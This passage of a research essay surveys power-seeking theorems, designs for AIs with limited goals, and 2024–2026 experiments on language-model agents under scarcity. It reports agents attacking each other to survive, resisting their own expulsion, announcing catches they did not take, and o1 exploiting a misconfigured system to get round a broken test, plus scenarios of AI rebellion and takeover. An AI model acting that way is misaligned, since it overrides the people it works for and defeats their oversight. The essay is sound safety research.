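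Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. The agent still takes the resources if its gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, the largest difference that the state of the region can make to its utility. Suppose the loss of a farm would lower the agent's utility by 3 units, and seizing it would yield 2 joules. An agent that gets 1 unit from each joule would gain only 2 units and leave the farm alone, but one that gets 2 units from each joule would gain 4 and take it. An AI whose goal has no limit can therefore become efficient enough to take resources that its regard for humans once stopped it from taking.

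Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells that hold a 1, a 0 or an X. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Take two regions with four cells each. The human region starts as 1010, and humans want it to stay that way. The other region starts as 0000, and the agent gives each 1 there a weight of 1. Its best plan depends on the weight it gives to 1s in the human region:

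| Weight on the human region | Human region at the end | Other region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 0.6 | 1X1X | 111X |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX |

An indifferent agent burns the whole human region for fuel. An agent that gives the region a weight of 0.6 keeps its 1s and burns its 0s. At a weight of 2, the agent burns most of the other region to "improve" the human one. In every case, humans lose the pattern they care about, 1010, because the agent values the number of 1s. This happens even when the agent cares more about the human region than about anything else.

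Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the idea that a powerful AI would leave people alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. In the model, an AI indifferent to people would take the energy on Earth as well, unless collecting it used more energy than it yielded. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that living things hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre, equal to ten days of sunlight.

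The reply is valid within the model, but the model idealises the agent. The agent finds the best possible plan, stands outside the world it acts on, and encounters other agents only as part of its environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits and say that real systems would have to rely on approximations. The model also assumes that the agent maximises some utility function. They name two ways to avoid the problem. One is not to build such agents, and the other is to give the agent the right goals for the region where humans live.

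### Counting the goals that favour more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did not assume that an agent had any particular goal. They asked what most goals would have in common. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, so an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. They define the power of a state *s* as

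POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from *s*. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can stay in either of two states or move between them has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

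The theorem counts ways of assigning rewards instead of relying on averages like these. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two states of the room in six ways. The 3 falls on shutdown in two of these and inside the room in four, so a far-sighted agent choosing between shutdown and the room does best by avoiding shutdown in those four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a copy of the possible futures after another, with the states relabelled, and no other action leads to those states. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Shutdown usually leaves only one possible future, so most goals favour avoiding it.

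The preference for more options can be very common and still weak. If the agent can move freely among *n* states with random rewards, its power is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). A second state adds 0.17 to its power, but the hundredth adds only 0.0001. Of the possible goals, 99% favour a room with 99 states over shutdown, yet under most of them the agent would gain almost nothing from one more state. The theorem shows that most goals favour more options, but the claim that an AI would always gain substantially from more resources also needs an argument about the size of the gain.

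The theorem also does not directly cover energy or land. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorem describes agents that always choose the best action, but a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to the behaviour that real systems learn.

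### Where the critics object

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents with many different goals would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors.

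Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept the bank example, since in their terms Thorstad has a large Δ. The disagreement is over whether a powerful AI would have one too. Their theorem takes the agent's values as given, so it doesn't settle this.

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the wrong premise. An AI's resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it if it were already trying to disempower them, but wouldn't show that the AI would try. He adds that being in a better position to achieve one's goals doesn't mean harming anyone, since the goal might be to save whales.

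Thorstad then describes Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the rooms outside have two, 98% of the ways of assigning rewards put the highest one in Dreamland. By the theorem's reasoning, most AIs would go in and stay there, so the danger would be easy to remedy. If a sophisticated AI would instead see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. He has considerable sympathy with this second answer, and it seems right. The number of states means little unless we know which differences between them matter to the AI. Companies train AI systems to achieve things in the outside world, and energy often helps with those goals, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

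Thorstad's last objection is that a behaviour isn't likely just because most rearrangements of the rewards would favour it. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer robbing her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create more rearrangements that favour crime. This doesn't make him likely to commit a crime, because the values he learned growing up were not random. He argues that an imperfectly trained superintelligent AI could likewise learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

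Because of this, the theorem alone can't give us a probability. Whether that is reassuring depends on training. An AI can learn what people consider wrong without giving that any weight in its objective, just as a fraudster may understand the law well. Thorstad reports that a chatbot refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but its answer is only weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do.

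In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows and, for the sake of argument, treats them as random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards keeping its present desires, as advocates of instrumental convergence predict, and towards choices that leave less to chance. In an online discussion of the paper, he explains that an action that allows more choices later belongs to more possible plans, which makes it more likely to be part of the best one. But such an action also tends to make the future less predictable, which counts against it. He does not know which effect would be stronger in a particular case. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering humans might itself reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

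### How much Tarsney recovers

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees that the earlier theorems are too narrow, because they assume a particular kind of goal or environment, and tries to prove a more general result. In his framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite number of outcomes. A position gives the agent power by letting it choose among *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's goals are random, and Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no goals are ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

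The agent is more likely to choose a position if it offers every lottery that another position offers, and some more. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it. Energy would extend the range in this way if it raised the chance of success in *any* project. Tarsney calls the link to resources somewhat tenuous, because the assumption that they help with every end is an idealisation.

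Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts what agents with random goals will do. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three perfect outcomes and one terrible one, does better in the first position, where it is certain of a perfect outcome, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one perfect outcome and three terrible ones, does better in the second position, where its chance of the perfect outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position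 gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

This problem becomes less serious as power becomes absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near-certainty would do well whatever its goals were, so most agents would want that much power unless their prospects were already very good or gaining it required a large sacrifice. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an AI with a real chance of near-absolute power than about one among many competitors.

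Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group will accept any pizza topping that anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. This is less true of energy, because energy used by one agent is unavailable to others. A result about acquiring energy would therefore bear more directly on human needs than a result about power in general, but it is also the result for which his support is weakest.

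Despite these objections, an AI that reliably pursues a goal will tend to seek more resources if they would still help with the goal, if they provide more than it takes to get them, and if nothing else in the goal outweighs the gain. More resources would help an AI answer as many questions as possible at almost any scale, but they would soon stop helping if its goal were to answer 1,000 questions with the least energy.

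That is much weaker than the premise of the impossibility claim, which is that *no* powerful AI can have and keep an objective that is limited or gives weight to humans. A result about most goals does not rule out the others, and in the small example above, two of the six ways of assigning the rewards favoured shutdown. The results are more worrying for a developer who does not know what goal a system has learned. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he says that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

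## Goals that can be satisfied with limited resources

If a modest amount of energy were enough for an AI's goal, the AI would have little reason to take more. The argument from scarcity depends on an AI always gaining from more resources, and researchers have proposed several designs for AIs that would gain little or nothing from them past some point.

Suppose an AI has to supply 100 water pumps and can use up to 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of stored energy. A nearby town will use whatever energy is left. The AI makes pumps in batches of 100. Each batch takes 100 MWh to make and is shipped separately, and one shipment in 100 never arrives.

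### Five limited designs

| Design | What the AI does | Energy left for the town |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Makes as many pumps as it can | None |
| Capped utility | Counts pumps only up to 100 | None, or 900 MWh with a small charge for energy |
| Satisficer | Accepts any plan that is good enough | Anything from none to 900 MWh |
| Quantiliser | Copies one of the better human plans at random | 800 MWh, with a 1% chance of none |
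| Side-effect penalty | Loses points for changing what it is able to do | 900 MWh |
| Steeply diminishing returns | Gains less and less from each MWh | 900 MWh if taking more is risky, otherwise none |

A *capped utility* stops counting at 100. If *n* pumps arrive, the AI's utility is

U = min(n, 100)

One batch should be enough if it arrives, but because it may not, each extra batch raises the expected utility, from 99 with one batch to 99.99 with two and 99.9999 with three. Making more batches carries no penalty, so an AI that maximises expected utility makes all ten. If it had more energy, it could also guard the road or count the pumps again, because success never becomes completely certain, even though its utility is capped.

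A small penalty for energy use solves this. At 0.01 points per MWh, the AI would lose 1 point by making a second batch and gain only 0.99, so it stops after one. Even at 0.0001 points per MWh, it stops after two. The penalty can be this small because each batch adds far fewer points than the one before, but it protects only the resources that the designers thought to include.

A *satisficer*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, chooses any plan *a* that reaches a threshold *t*:

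E[U(a)] ≥ t

If the threshold is 99, one batch is enough, but ten are also acceptable. The rule allows either, so the town's share depends on which acceptable plan the AI finds first.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser* in 2016. As *When to use quantilization* defines it, a *q*-quantiliser ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The base distribution could be the actions people would take, weighted by likelihood. Suppose that of 1,000 human managers, 900 would make one batch, 99 would make two, and one would use the whole store to make ten. A 0.1-quantiliser would pick at random from the best tenth of these plans by expected utility, which consists of the 99 plans for two batches and the single plan for ten.

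Choosing from the top tenth of plans raises the chance of the extreme plan from 0.1% to 1%. It can make any plan at most ten times as likely, so, as Taylor proved, a 0.1-quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. At *q* = 0.001, however, the AI would always choose the extreme plan.

Random choice also helps when the AI's observed reward is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that visits every state and then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 100 states are above the threshold, one of them only because of a broken sensor, the agent has a 1% chance of ending up in that one. An agent that maximised observed reward would choose that state if its observed reward were the highest.

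Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorem about options, also developed a side-effect penalty with other colleagues. It is called *attainable utility preservation*, and it replaces the reward R for an action *a* in state *s* with

R(s, a) − (λ ÷ N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is how well the AI could later achieve another goal *i*, ∅ means doing nothing, N is the number of other goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the only other goal is making chairs, which take 1 MWh each, then each batch of pumps uses energy that could have made 100 chairs. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is 1 point per batch, and the AI again stops after one batch. At any λ above 0.99, it would make no pumps.

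Unlike a penalty for using energy, this penalty also applies to gains in ability. The AI would lose 10 points for seizing a second store of 1,000 MWh, far more than it would gain from the extra certainty. But the formula measures only the AI's abilities, so it might not penalize the AI for poisoning the townspeople's river if the AI could still make chairs just as well.

Finally, an AI's gains from resources can shrink steeply without ever stopping. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a research organisation's proposal for training AI systems, recommends the utility function

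u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where *w* is the AI's wealth and α sets how fast the gains shrink. If wealth is measured in MWh and α is 0.05, then 100 MWh gives a utility of 0.993 and the whole store gives almost exactly 1. The AI would still take the whole store if it could do so safely. But suppose the town will hand over 100 MWh with a probability of 99%, while an attempt to seize everything has a 95% chance of success and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. The offer is worth 0.983 and the attempt 0.95, so the AI accepts the offer. An AI that valued every MWh equally would compare 99 with 950 and try to seize the store.

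### Whether "good enough" lasts

In the essay on sunlight, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that satisficing is unstable because a satisficer can meet its goal by building a maximiser. He compares the satisficer to a very lazy person who could build hard-working genies. The pump satisficer, for example, could write a program that makes as many pumps as possible. That program would almost certainly deliver the first 100 pumps, which is enough to meet the satisficer's threshold, but it would leave nothing for the town.

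This shows only that a satisficer may build a maximiser, not that it will. Sending one batch also passes the threshold, and is simpler. The objection is stronger when the task is hard, because the easiest plan that works may then be to hand the task to a powerful optimiser. An AI that makes thousands of decisions needs to choose such a plan only once to create one.

Some of the other designs do better. With a penalty of 0.01 points per MWh, a capped AI that created a successor to use the whole store would lose 10 points and gain less than 1 compared with sending one batch, provided the penalty covers energy used by programs the AI creates. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid handing decisions to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. That depends on what people normally do. Handing over decisions would no longer be bizarre if managers routinely gave their hardest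 problems to the most powerful AI they could find.

Quantilisers have other weaknesses. Taylor found that they behave poorly in repeated games, and the pump example suggests one reason. A quantiliser with a 1% chance of choosing the extreme plan on each order has a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 100 orders, compared with about 10% for the human managers. A quantiliser's safety also depends mostly on its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem about options to other decision rules, including quantilisers whose base distribution gives every possible option equal weight. In an online reply to a reader, Forethought says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

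Steeply diminishing returns are more stable than satisficing, because an AI with Forethought's utility function is still an expected-utility maximiser. Its preferences are consistent, so nobody can lead it in circles like Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Repeating a gamble doesn't change its preferences either. With α = 0.01 per dollar, it values a 50% chance of $100 the same as a sure $38. Ten independent gambles like this are worth $380 to it, so it would still prefer ten sure payments of $40. Many other risk-averse agents would refuse a single gamble but accept a long enough series of them, because gains and losses average out.

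### One unlimited component

Training may not give an AI a single, simple goal. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a person needs only a limited amount of oxygen but may want to go on improving the world indefinitely. Together, these preferences have no limit. Yudkowsky expects the same of an AI whose utility function has a hundred unplanned parts, because at least one would probably always benefit a little from more energy.

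To see how little it takes, give the capped AI a slight liking for garden gnomes, which take 1 MWh each:

U = min(n, 100) + 0.001 × gnomes

The AI makes two batches of pumps. A third batch would add less than 0.01 points of utility, while 100 gnomes would add 0.1, so the AI spends the remaining 800 MWh on gnomes. The gnomes use 80% of the energy but provide less than 1% of the AI's utility.

Any charge above 0.001 points per MWh would put a stop to the gnomes, so an unlimited component matters only if it outweighs every reason to hold back. How much regard for people that would take is a separate question. But a component that is negligible at small scales can dominate at large ones. Add a term to Forethought's function:

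u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + w ÷ 10¹²

An AI's utility function might never exceed 1 except for a tiny extra term worth a trillionth per dollar. For $1,000 the extra term adds a billionth, which no test would detect. For a prize of $10¹⁵ it adds 1,000, a thousand times the maximum of the original function. If the AI had a 50% chance of seizing that prize and a 51% chance of getting paid if it cooperated, it would refuse any offer below about $980 trillion.

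Forethought conjectures that training could prevent this. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and knew that twice the resources would make twice as many, would not act as if extra resources mattered less and less. Training it to act that way would have to change its values, its beliefs about resources or its basic rationality. Forethought expects the values to change, because mistaken beliefs or irrational choices would reduce the AI's reward elsewhere in training. The argument is plausible for values that affect behaviour during training. A term as small as the one above would not affect behaviour then, so training would create no pressure to remove it.

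### Commercial pressure

Even if a limited design works, companies may not want it. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a start-up would carry on. He thinks only an international treaty could end this competition.

He also argues that training AI systems on harder problems makes them more tenacious. His example is a 2024 evaluation in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. The target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test, but o1 kept trying. It scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the text.

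This is good evidence of persistence, but an AI can be persistent without having an unlimited goal. o1 needed one piece of text, and more resources would not have improved it. A company can profit from an AI that works very hard to deliver exactly 100 pumps, because it can order another 100 the next day. Commercial pressure toward unlimited goals is therefore weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. This may not help the town, though, because if the company keeps ordering, an AI with a limited goal will still empty the store in ten batches.

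Yudkowsky's other example is Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. He says a version that conceded a pawn or two once it was sure to win would be no simpler to build. Readers of the essay replied with the example of HexHex, a program that learned to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. HexHex's training rewarded it for its probability of winning. When it was sure to win, it often didn't take the quickest route, and some opponents thought it was being mean. Its developers tried penalising long games, but this either had no effect or made it play worse, so the version that didn't hurry to win was the simpler one to build.

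HexHex refutes the idea that training a program to win must make it press every advantage. It is much weaker evidence about energy, because in Hex the program can become practically certain to win and then the game ends, while in a factory there is always another way to make failure less likely. The longer games also gave HexHex's opponents nothing they could use, since they still lost, and the extra moves took computing power that its reward did not count. An AI that is indifferent to spare resources might leave them alone or waste them.

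### Proposals and tests in 2026

Forethought would use diminishing returns to make cooperation cheap. Imagine a misaligned AI that thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it everything and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars for cooperating. With α = 0.01 per dollar, it cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

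which takes about $394. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of whatever a successful rebellion would win it. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for superintelligent work.

The offer fails if the AI thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than payment. Because its utility cannot exceed 1, a larger payment can't make up for the difference. Forethought accepts this, and hopes that deals with weaker AI systems would produce the safety research needed to align stronger ones. An AI can also be too risk-averse, in which case it might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

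Forethought argues that risk-averse AI systems would still be useful to companies. Hedge-fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their bonuses lead them to take more risks with the fund's. Companies could pay AI systems in a similar way. If that is right, commercial pressure is less of an obstacle to risk-averse AI than to an AI that stops working.

Existing models are mostly becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral in their test. Newer models more often calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose, so the trend is not inevitable.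 Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts when working on its own.

Training can change these choices. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to be risk-averse when the stakes were low, then tested it on astronomically large stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option, which stood for cooperation, 2% of the time. After the most successful methods, including training on worked examples, it did so about 70% of the time. The effect is large, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet reliable enough for a failsafe.

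Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described risk aversion as part of a model's character, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to act as if they were always given this description. The Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly like models that were given it, while the Qwen models improved much less. But on questions in unfamiliar formats, the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers and similar data. With the Gemma models, those other methods did at least as well. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

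Both experiments are based on a benchmark that prompts models to imagine they have a bank account. Forethought has also proposed running lotteries with real prizes during training and letting the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, unless they are caught behaving dangerously. Its central case is an AI that mostly wants to help but tries so hard to get high scores that its safety research becomes careless. Satisfying its desire for high scores might let it do the research properly. Redwood Research would still rather avoid creating such desires, and would not satisfy them if that made the AI less useful or more ambitious.

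One commenter suggested deliberately training an AI to have a preference that takes few resources to satisfy, such as wanting a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk. The AI would value later moments less, with half the total value falling in the first three years. Only 1% of the value would remain after 20 years, so the AI would gain almost nothing from a slow plan to take over the world, though it could still gain a little by guarding the desk.

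## What AI systems do in experiments when resources are short

Most of these designs assume that developers can control, or at least find out, what an AI is trying to achieve. One way to find out is to watch what it does, and researchers have put language models into simulations where food, fish or electricity runs short.

A model that grabs resources in such a test may be imitating people. It learned from human writing, in which starving characters often fight, and a prompt about starvation may lead it to continue that kind of story. It may instead be pursuing a task that needs the resource. Or it may have a stable tendency to acquire resources, whatever its task and however the prompt describes the situation.

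If the model is imitating, new wording should change its behaviour even when the rules stay the same. If it is pursuing a limited task, it should stop taking resources once it has enough. If it has a stable drive to acquire resources, it should keep taking them regardless of the wording and even after it has enough. Evidence of such a drive would be the most direct support for the premise that an AI always gains from having more.

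### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30 by 30 grid. A language model controlled each agent. At every step, it received a description of the nearby squares and selected an action. Moving used 2 units of energy and standing still used 1, while reaching a food source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt listed these actions but included no instruction to survive.

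In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each, and there was no food anywhere. A second version added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in the "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
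| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran for each figure, but it was almost certainly six. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816. One trial with two shares and five trials with none would give those figures.

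GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the prompt included a sentence mentioning a game. If that sentence made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 8% of the time. Zero attacks in six trials is also weak evidence that a model rarely attacks, because a model that attacked in 30% of trials would still produce that result about 12% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" version because its aggression otherwise reflects a genuine survival instinct. Imitation of human writing explains the drop at least as well, since people write differently about games than about starvation. One agent announced its attack with "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings," which could come from a film script. The prompt also offered "attack and kill" as an option, although milder wording gave similar results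 in preliminary runs. The only energy available was the neighbour's, which would have kept the attacker alive for at most 20 more steps.

In another test, the agents had to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but it complied in only a third of trials when the path crossed poison and the prompt stated that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override a task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have turned back, because the prompt did not specify whether the agent would live long enough to reach it.

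In larger simulations with plenty of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had ample energy and the population had reached its limit of 60. An agent whose goal could be fully satisfied would behave this way. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, which is different from hoarding.

### Emptying the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can conserve a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the stock never recovers. Two other versions use the same mathematics but replace the fish with pasture or clean river water.

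Together, the agents can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most of the 2024 models destroyed the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the rate fell to 33.3%.

These failures are poor evidence of a drive for resources. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month got 100 tonnes of fish, when they could have taken 600 over a year by holding back. An AI that wanted as much fish as possible and understood how the lake worked would have protected it. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models being unable to work out the long-term effects of their catches. The models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

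Newer models can take either more or less than they announce. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes two cases from a fishing game in which three agents announced their catches in advance. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take no fish and then took five, reasoning that the lake could sustain it. In the other, it announced two and took none, reasoning that the lake might collapse.

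### Draining a shared battery

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with electricity and newer models, namely GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of the same model each managed a household that produced power by day and needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. After using its own surplus, each household was 2.75 kWh short, so the four together needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. The reserve refilled itself, fastest when half full. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own electricity service going and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve could supply later. The agents could not communicate.

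Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only how fast the reserve refilled, and ran each model ten times at each speed for 24 rounds:

| Fastest refill per round | Demand per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% to 0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39% to 58% |

At the slowest speed, the reserve was effectively empty at the end of at least one round in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to buy expensive grid power, and they made nearly all of these purchases in the second half of the run. Demand exceeded the fastest refill by only 1.83 kWh, so if each household had cut its night-time use by about 5%, the reserve could have kept up, at least at first.

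Selfishness alone does not explain the collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they gave each round 95% as much weight as the one before. At 90%, they would drain it, much as the models did. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but they could also have drained the reserve because they planned poorly, did not fully understand how it refilled, or failed to coordinate. The experiment cannot distinguish these causes. More reasoning helped Gemini, whose average shortfall fell from 46% to 10%, but not GPT or Grok.

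The rules never let an agent request more than its unmet demand, so the first row of the table doesn't show whether these models would hoard the shared energy if they could. The experiment does show that agents with a limited, ordinary task can ruin a shared resource when it becomes scarce, although the argument from scarcity usually assumes a much greedier AI.

### Voting on who has to leave

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adapts the GovSim fishery and lets agents make laws. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that cannot cover this from its catch or savings is permanently removed. Agents write laws as short computer programs that can limit catches, move savings or expel a member, and a law takes effect if a majority votes for it. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini,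 with five runs each.

When the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, 75% of communities with lawmaking lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without it. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. When the yield fell to 28, enough for four agents but not five, only 2.5% of communities with lawmaking avoided starvation, and none without it did.

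The agents often recognized that a member had to be removed, and proposals to expel one were common. But when the preview of a law named the member it would remove, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. Agents also voted differently when they were at risk themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own bill 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% when it named Qwen's own agent.

This apparent self-preservation was easy to change. Rehm asked the models to vote on the same law expelling a named agent, with a different note added to the prompt each time. A single sentence could raise agents' support for their *own* removal from 2.5% to 91%. Across five of these notes, support differed by at most 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 points when the lake could not feed everyone. Telling agents that removal required due process reduced support more than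 telling them that the removed agent would die.

When communities began with 100 units in their treasury, proposals to expel members almost disappeared, and 10 of 40 communities kept all five members. Letting the models reason for longer produced the same overall rate of survival without starvation, 27.5%, but every one of those successes involved expelling someone. The two groups reached the same rate in very different ways, which is a reason to be careful with any single measure of cooperation.

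### Bounded goals over a hundred steps

The designs in the previous section would limit an AI's objectives. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stay within limits made clear by a prompt and a running score. It used two small and now dated models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each through ten 100-step trials of every task.

In one task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting level close to a target. It could raise the level but not lower it. It earned 1 point for each unit it added, but when the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level close to the target.

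When the models had two independent levels to maintain, they often did well for a while and then began to push one level upwards. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the same level, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and by step 99 it was adding 325. The level ended almost 11,000 units above the target. The 325-unit addition earned 325 points, but the penalty for the excess was more than 100,000 points.

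In another task, the models had to build up two totals by dividing ten units between them at each step, with diminishing returns on both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same total from step 11 to the end. At the final step, those units added about 0.9 points, but they would have added about 6.3 in the other total, even before counting a penalty for imbalance. An explicit hint to keep the totals balanced improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

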